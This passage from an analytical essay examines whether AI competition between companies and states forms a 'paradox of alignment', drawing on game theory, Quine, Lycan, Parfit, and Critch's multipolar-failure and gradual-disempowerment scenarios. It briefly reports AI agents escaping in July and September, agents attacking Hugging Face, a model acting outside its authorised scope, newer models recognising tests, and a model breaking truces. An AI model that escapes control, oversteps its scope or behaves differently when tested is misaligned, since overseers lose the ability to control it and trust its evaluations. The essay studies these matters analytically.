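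thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but doubts that the strategy is a good bargain. To set an example at the frontier, Anthropic has to stay near the frontier, which encourages everyone else to speed up too. Thezvi also reports that the promise on evaluators has not fully survived. The companies have let them in, but without the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Amodei himself rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. On that point he accepts much of the reasoning behind Switch.

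Governments have also made agreements, but weaker ones. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press describes as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

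The accord could be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt and the auditors give each of them good evidence about the others. It has no penalties, so it would fail in a prisoner's dilemma. The dialogue with China gives the two governments a way to talk about accidents, but neither has agreed through it to limit its weapons.

### Does the market reward alignment?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has pushed companies towards alignment, because the pressure to release new models has given them strong reasons to build better tools for finding and fixing bad behaviour. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with another model and tries to draw out deception, flattery or sabotage. A third model then scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said this gives developers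 the first alignment score they can work to improve. Those scores improved substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while their models became more capable.

This is good evidence that competition and progress on alignment can coexist, but not that one caused the other. The scores might have improved faster with less pressure to release. Rinehart also says that nothing guarantees the trend will continue as models become much more capable. He wrote in April, before the summer's incidents. If newer models recognise tests more often, a good score is also weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be.

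Rinehart makes an exception of xAI, which he calls "a different story altogether". If customers reliably rewarded alignment, a company that neglected it should suffer, yet the Pentagon accepted xAI as a supplier for classified work. The market Rinehart describes probably rewards alignment in the sense of doing what the customer wants. No customer wants deception or sabotage, so removing them helps a developer sell its model, but it is much harder to sell customers a rule that restricts what they can do.

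Companies copy each other's methods. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and minimising harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the new version resembles Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. But OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow it, so for now this is evidence of what companies want to be seen to value.

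Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports the opposite view, that money will always matter more than safety. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion over the next five years on expanding AI, and the leading laboratories will have to outpace competitors to profit from it. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, which they can justify only by steadily improving their models. Kokotajlo told Mills that he doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely, and that the researchers scaling it "are doing something wrong". Others she quotes are more hopeful. An executive at Palantir, a defence software company, thinks people can work out how to scale AI safely, and Trump, among others, points to legal liability as a reason for companies to make their products safe.

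Mills describes incentives, which don't determine what companies will do. OpenAI and Anthropic already faced most of these pressures when they paused, and a company about to sell shares has a lot to lose from another break-in like July's. But shareholders who have paid for rapid growth may be less patient than the present owners, and the companies haven't yet faced that pressure.

### Nobody has chosen an uncontrolled system

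All of this evidence concerns limits, safeguards and pace. No developer or government has knowingly deployed a system that it expected to disobey it. OpenAI shut down its agents when they escaped in July and September, and it kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, at some commercial cost, after the model acted outside its authorised scope. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as writing, about AI that improves itself with no human involvement, that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This is what one would expect for uncontrolled systems if the argument against Switch is correct.

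Exame, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, reports that some unreleased models at both companies are more capable than their predecessors and harder to control. Some may never be released. Employees have discussed keeping future models inside the laboratories or stopping the training of more advanced ones. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company has committed to a general halt.

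Keeping a model in-house would remove the pressure to make it attractive to customers, but Anthropic told Axios that the risk would remain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released to anyone. Laboratories want their best models for their own research, and a rival's progress gives them a reason to use those models more freely.

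## Is it a paradox, or a familiar dilemma under another name?

Mark Sainsbury's *Paradoxes* (1988) defines a paradox as "an apparently unacceptable conclusion derived by apparently acceptable reasoning from apparently acceptable premisses". Sneddon (2012), in *Recipes for Moral Paradox*, calls the definition well known, but notes that the philosopher Michael Clark thinks some important paradoxes don't fit it. The five-step argument fits Sainsbury's definition fairly well. Each step sounds plausible on its own, yet it seems absurd that two governments, each looking after its own interests, should end up in a war that neither can win.

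Sainsbury's definition leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, distinguished three kinds of paradox.

- A veridical paradox has a true conclusion that only sounds absurd. Frederic, in *The Pirates of Penzance*, is 21 but has had only five birthdays, because his birthday is 29 February.
- A falsidical paradox has a false conclusion and a fallacy in its argument. One "proof" that 2 = 1 sets x equal to 1 and then divides both sides of an equation by x − 1, which is zero.
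- An antinomy reaches a contradiction through reasoning that everyone trusts, so people have to give up or restrict some of that reasoning. "This sentence is false" is true if it is false, and false if it is true.

The five-step argument leads to an unwelcome conclusion but not a contradiction, so it is not an antinomy. Two governments can each make the best choice for itself and both do worse than if neither had.

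If "unaligned" means "unconstrained" throughout, each side gains by switching to unconstrained systems, and those systems carry some risk, then the conclusion follows and the argument is at most a veridical paradox. It seems absurd only because people tend to assume that a choice that is better for each side, whatever the other does, must be better for both when both make it. The prisoner's dilemma shows that this assumption is false.

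"At most" is needed because a veridical paradox must have a true conclusion. Frederic is fictional, so Quine took the conclusion to be that a man *can* be 4n years old on his nth birthday. The equivalent claim here, that competitors *can* all lose by dropping their limits, is true. Whether the United States and China *would* both lose this way depends on premises that may be false.

The argument contains a fallacy if the meaning of "unaligned" shifts partway through, from fleets that obey to fleets that don't. Quine pointed out that fallacies sometimes lead to true conclusions, so an argument is falsidical only if its conclusion is also false. The conclusion here would have to be that well-informed governments will knowingly give control of a war to powerful systems that obey nobody. That is almost certainly false, though a government might do it by mistake.

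Lycan (2010), in *What, exactly, is a paradox?*, adds a kind of paradox that Quine left out, in which the reasoning is valid but a premise that looks true is false. The five-step argument is of this kind if "unaligned" means "uncontrolled" throughout, because Switch is then false. Lycan also notes that anyone can turn a falsidical paradox into this kind by filling the gap in its reasoning with a plausible but false premise. In the drone war, that premise would be that removing a system's limits also means losing control of it, which the experiments on emergent misalignment don't support in general.

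Lycan mainly objects that Quine's labels depend on what people already believe. A valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. One reader may take the five steps as a reason to expect disaster. Another, who is sure that governments would avoid a disaster they could foresee, may conclude that Switch or Cost is false.

Lycan treats a paradox as a set of plausible claims that can't all be true, and he thinks paradoxes come in degrees. In a severe one, the claims are all highly plausible and none is clearly weaker than the rest. If the claims are not very plausible on average, he sees only "an array of competing theories". By this standard the paradox of alignment is mild, since the evidence for Cost is patchy and nobody has measured how decisive a drone war would be.

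### When every system does its job

The philosopher Derek Parfit's work on self-defeating theories suggests a stronger version. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) asked whether a moral theory could tell people to do things that would frustrate their own moral aims. He later distinguished several ways this could happen, which Adams (1989) summarises in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*. The self-defeat is direct if it comes from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect if it comes from trying or being disposed to do so. It is individual if people frustrate their own aims by following the theory themselves, and collective if everyone's aims suffer when everyone follows it.

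A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well when all successfully follow it than when nobody does. The usual example is self-interest in a prisoner's dilemma. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, stresses that nobody in this case has made a mistake. Everyone has all the relevant information and follows self-interest correctly, yet all end up worse off than if they had followed some other strategy.

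Parfit's case of two parents, which the blog post *solving prisoners dilemma* (2005) discusses, is a closer parallel to AI. The parents can't communicate, and each can either give their own child a benefit worth, say, 2 or enable the other parent to give their child a benefit worth 3. Whatever the other parent does, each can add 2 to what their own child gets by choosing the smaller benefit. If both do this, each child gets 2, but if both had helped the other parent, each child would have got 3. Common-sense morality tells parents to put their own children first, so two parents who follow it perfectly leave both children worse off.

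If we replace each parent with an AI system and each child with its principal, we get the strongest version of the paradox. Every system is perfectly aligned with its own principal, yet every principal does worse than if the systems had all followed some other policy. This version involves no unaligned system, and nobody has to drop a limit, so it doesn't depend on Cost or on two meanings of "unaligned". Better methods of aligning each system with its principal wouldn't help, because that alignment is already perfect.

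But little in this version is specific to AI. Generals and lawyers can also serve their own sides faithfully and leave every side worse off. If two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, AI systems that act for them face a dilemma that already existed. Someone who thinks AI makes the problem worse has to explain why such situations would become more common or harder to escape.

Parfit held that an acceptable moral theory can never be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson disputes this. If Parfit is right, a system that always puts its principal first is not following an acceptable morality. It might do better to give some weight to other people's interests, even when its principal would rather it didn't.

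### Multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment

In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which comes close to this version. It describes ways humanity might die out in a "multipolar" world, meaning one with several powerful actors, without any single person or machine causing it.

In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people goods at very low prices, so it is hard to persuade a court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The web gradually uses up things that people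 need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up.

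Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, argued in a comment (as tkgilbert) that market structure, including monopolies, regulators and unions, explains such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms. If so, aligning one company's system might achieve little, because other companies would carry on the process. Critch wanted researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure and helping AI-run organisations cooperate, as well as on the systems themselves.

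One of Critch's shorter stories is more like the drone war. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if its system detects one. A system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. It makes no difference whether the computer retaliates by itself or human officers do so under orders. The malfunction means that not every system did its job, but Critch argues that the policy of deterring threats with threats was also an essential cause.

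In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to culture and government. They argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need people to pay taxes and serve in armies. States funded by oil have less reason to listen to their citizens, and AI could put many more states in that position. Companies and governments that keep people in charge would tend to lose out to those that don't.

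They argue that society can drift away from what people want "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would cover whole societies of people and machines.

Neither work quite describes the strongest version of the paradox. Critch says that the companies' real objectives are opaque and result from training for productive business practices, so the systems are not perfectly aligned with their owners. A "local specification" may also fail to capture what a principal wants.

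Many of the people who lose out in Kulveit and colleagues' account aren't principals. A worker who loses her job to AI may have no AI system acting for her, and the company's owners might prosper for decades. Economists would call her loss an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. The paper's argument is about collective self-defeat only once the owners and governments lose control as well.

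### Would aligned systems find a way out?

Christiano objected in the comments that the systems in Critch's stories are misaligned in the ordinary sense. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI system were aligned with the shareholders. An aligned company might automate just as fast and trade in the same network, but it would use the proceeds for its owners. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as the machines in the story work to secure electricity. It would also warn its board, because it would want people's help in avoiding a catastrophe. In his view, the systems in the story know they could do much better for their principals but don't care.

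Critch, the critic who described an automated chief executive that stops checking in with its board, replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, each board gives up alignment gradually. The companies can reach agreements on simple aims, such as increasing production, but not on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values.

He thought small imperfections could add up. He pointed out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives a number very close to 0. This comparison works only if the errors compound. A system that is nearly aligned might instead help people correct its remaining faults. Critch acknowledged this possibility but doubted it would happen reliably.

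Another participant suggested that the dispute might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If one team could keep the system on course with a couple of days' work, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition is to blame for the missed check-ins. If the check-ins require effort equal to a large share of what training took, it seems fairer to call the system itself misaligned.

People can also easily mistake what a principal wants. One commenter noted that a company can raise its share price by harming the society its shareholders live in, or by ruining a rival whose shares they also own. If many companies do this, all their shareholders could lose even though every system does what its company asked. The example still supports Christiano's view, because a system that raises the share price at the shareholders' expense is not aligned with the shareholders.

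Carl Shulman argued that governments would intervene. He estimated the world economy at more than $130 trillion, of which the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for over $40 trillion and China for over $14 trillion. If these governments had AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extinction, the advisers would warn the leaders of their own deaths. A few powers could then force everyone to slow down and accept a large alignment tax without falling behind smaller rivals.

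Shulman said this might change if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers before those powers could stop them. He also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century. Neither gave measurements to support these judgements.

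Shulman's argument is most persuasive about extinction, because leaders would die along with everyone else. It is less persuasive about the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which leaders might escape. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, and an adviser that serves only the government might not object if it neglects them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state also gains power over people who depend on it for a share of the wealth from AI. But they still see aligning individual systems as part of the solution, since one of their proposals is to give people AI delegates that represent their interests faithfully.

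AI systems might also help their principals reach agreements. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if there was some chance that its rivals would do the same. She thought the question needed more research. Gauthier's analysis suggests one difficulty, which is that being cooperative benefits an agent only if others can recognise it.

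Christiano agreed that an aligned system would not automatically succeed at bargaining, so the strongest version could still hold. The parents in Parfit's example might each promise to help the other's child if they could communicate. AI systems can communicate, but a promise is little use unless the other side has reason to believe it, and Claude Opus 5 often broke its truces in Andon Labs' vending simulation. Competition law may also prevent company boards from agreeing to slow down.

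In a prisoner's dilemma with no enforceable agreement, a perfectly aligned adviser might warn its government about the loss both sides would suffer, but fail to find a deal that would hold. It would then have to advise the government to drop its limits, and that advice would be correct. Critch's main story seems to need misaligned systems, as Christiano says, but the strongest version of the paradox needs only principals who can't make an agreement that holds.

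### What the word "paradox" adds

In 2016 RAND described a dilemma in which a single military had to choose between defeat and eroding its principles. A race to the bottom involves several competitors, but it also implies that they lower their standards. Critch counts AI companies racing to the bottom on safety as only one example of the processes that worry him. In the strongest version of the paradox, nobody has to lower any standards, and everyone can lose even though each system is aligned with its principal. Neither "dilemma" nor "race to the bottom" describes this, so the word "paradox" is useful.

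For the drone war, "paradox" is less helpful than the names from game theory. A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma call for different agreements, but "paradox" doesn't distinguish them. It also makes the outcome sound unavoidable, even though both governments would keep their limits if they thought the danger was great enough.

The word "paradox" also makes alignment sound like the problem, when the governments' difficulty is that they can't trust or enforce an agreement. It may also suggest that they could escape by thinking more clearly. Frederic's age stops being puzzling once we remember leap years, but two governments in a prisoner's dilemma could understand their situation perfectly and still both drop their limits.
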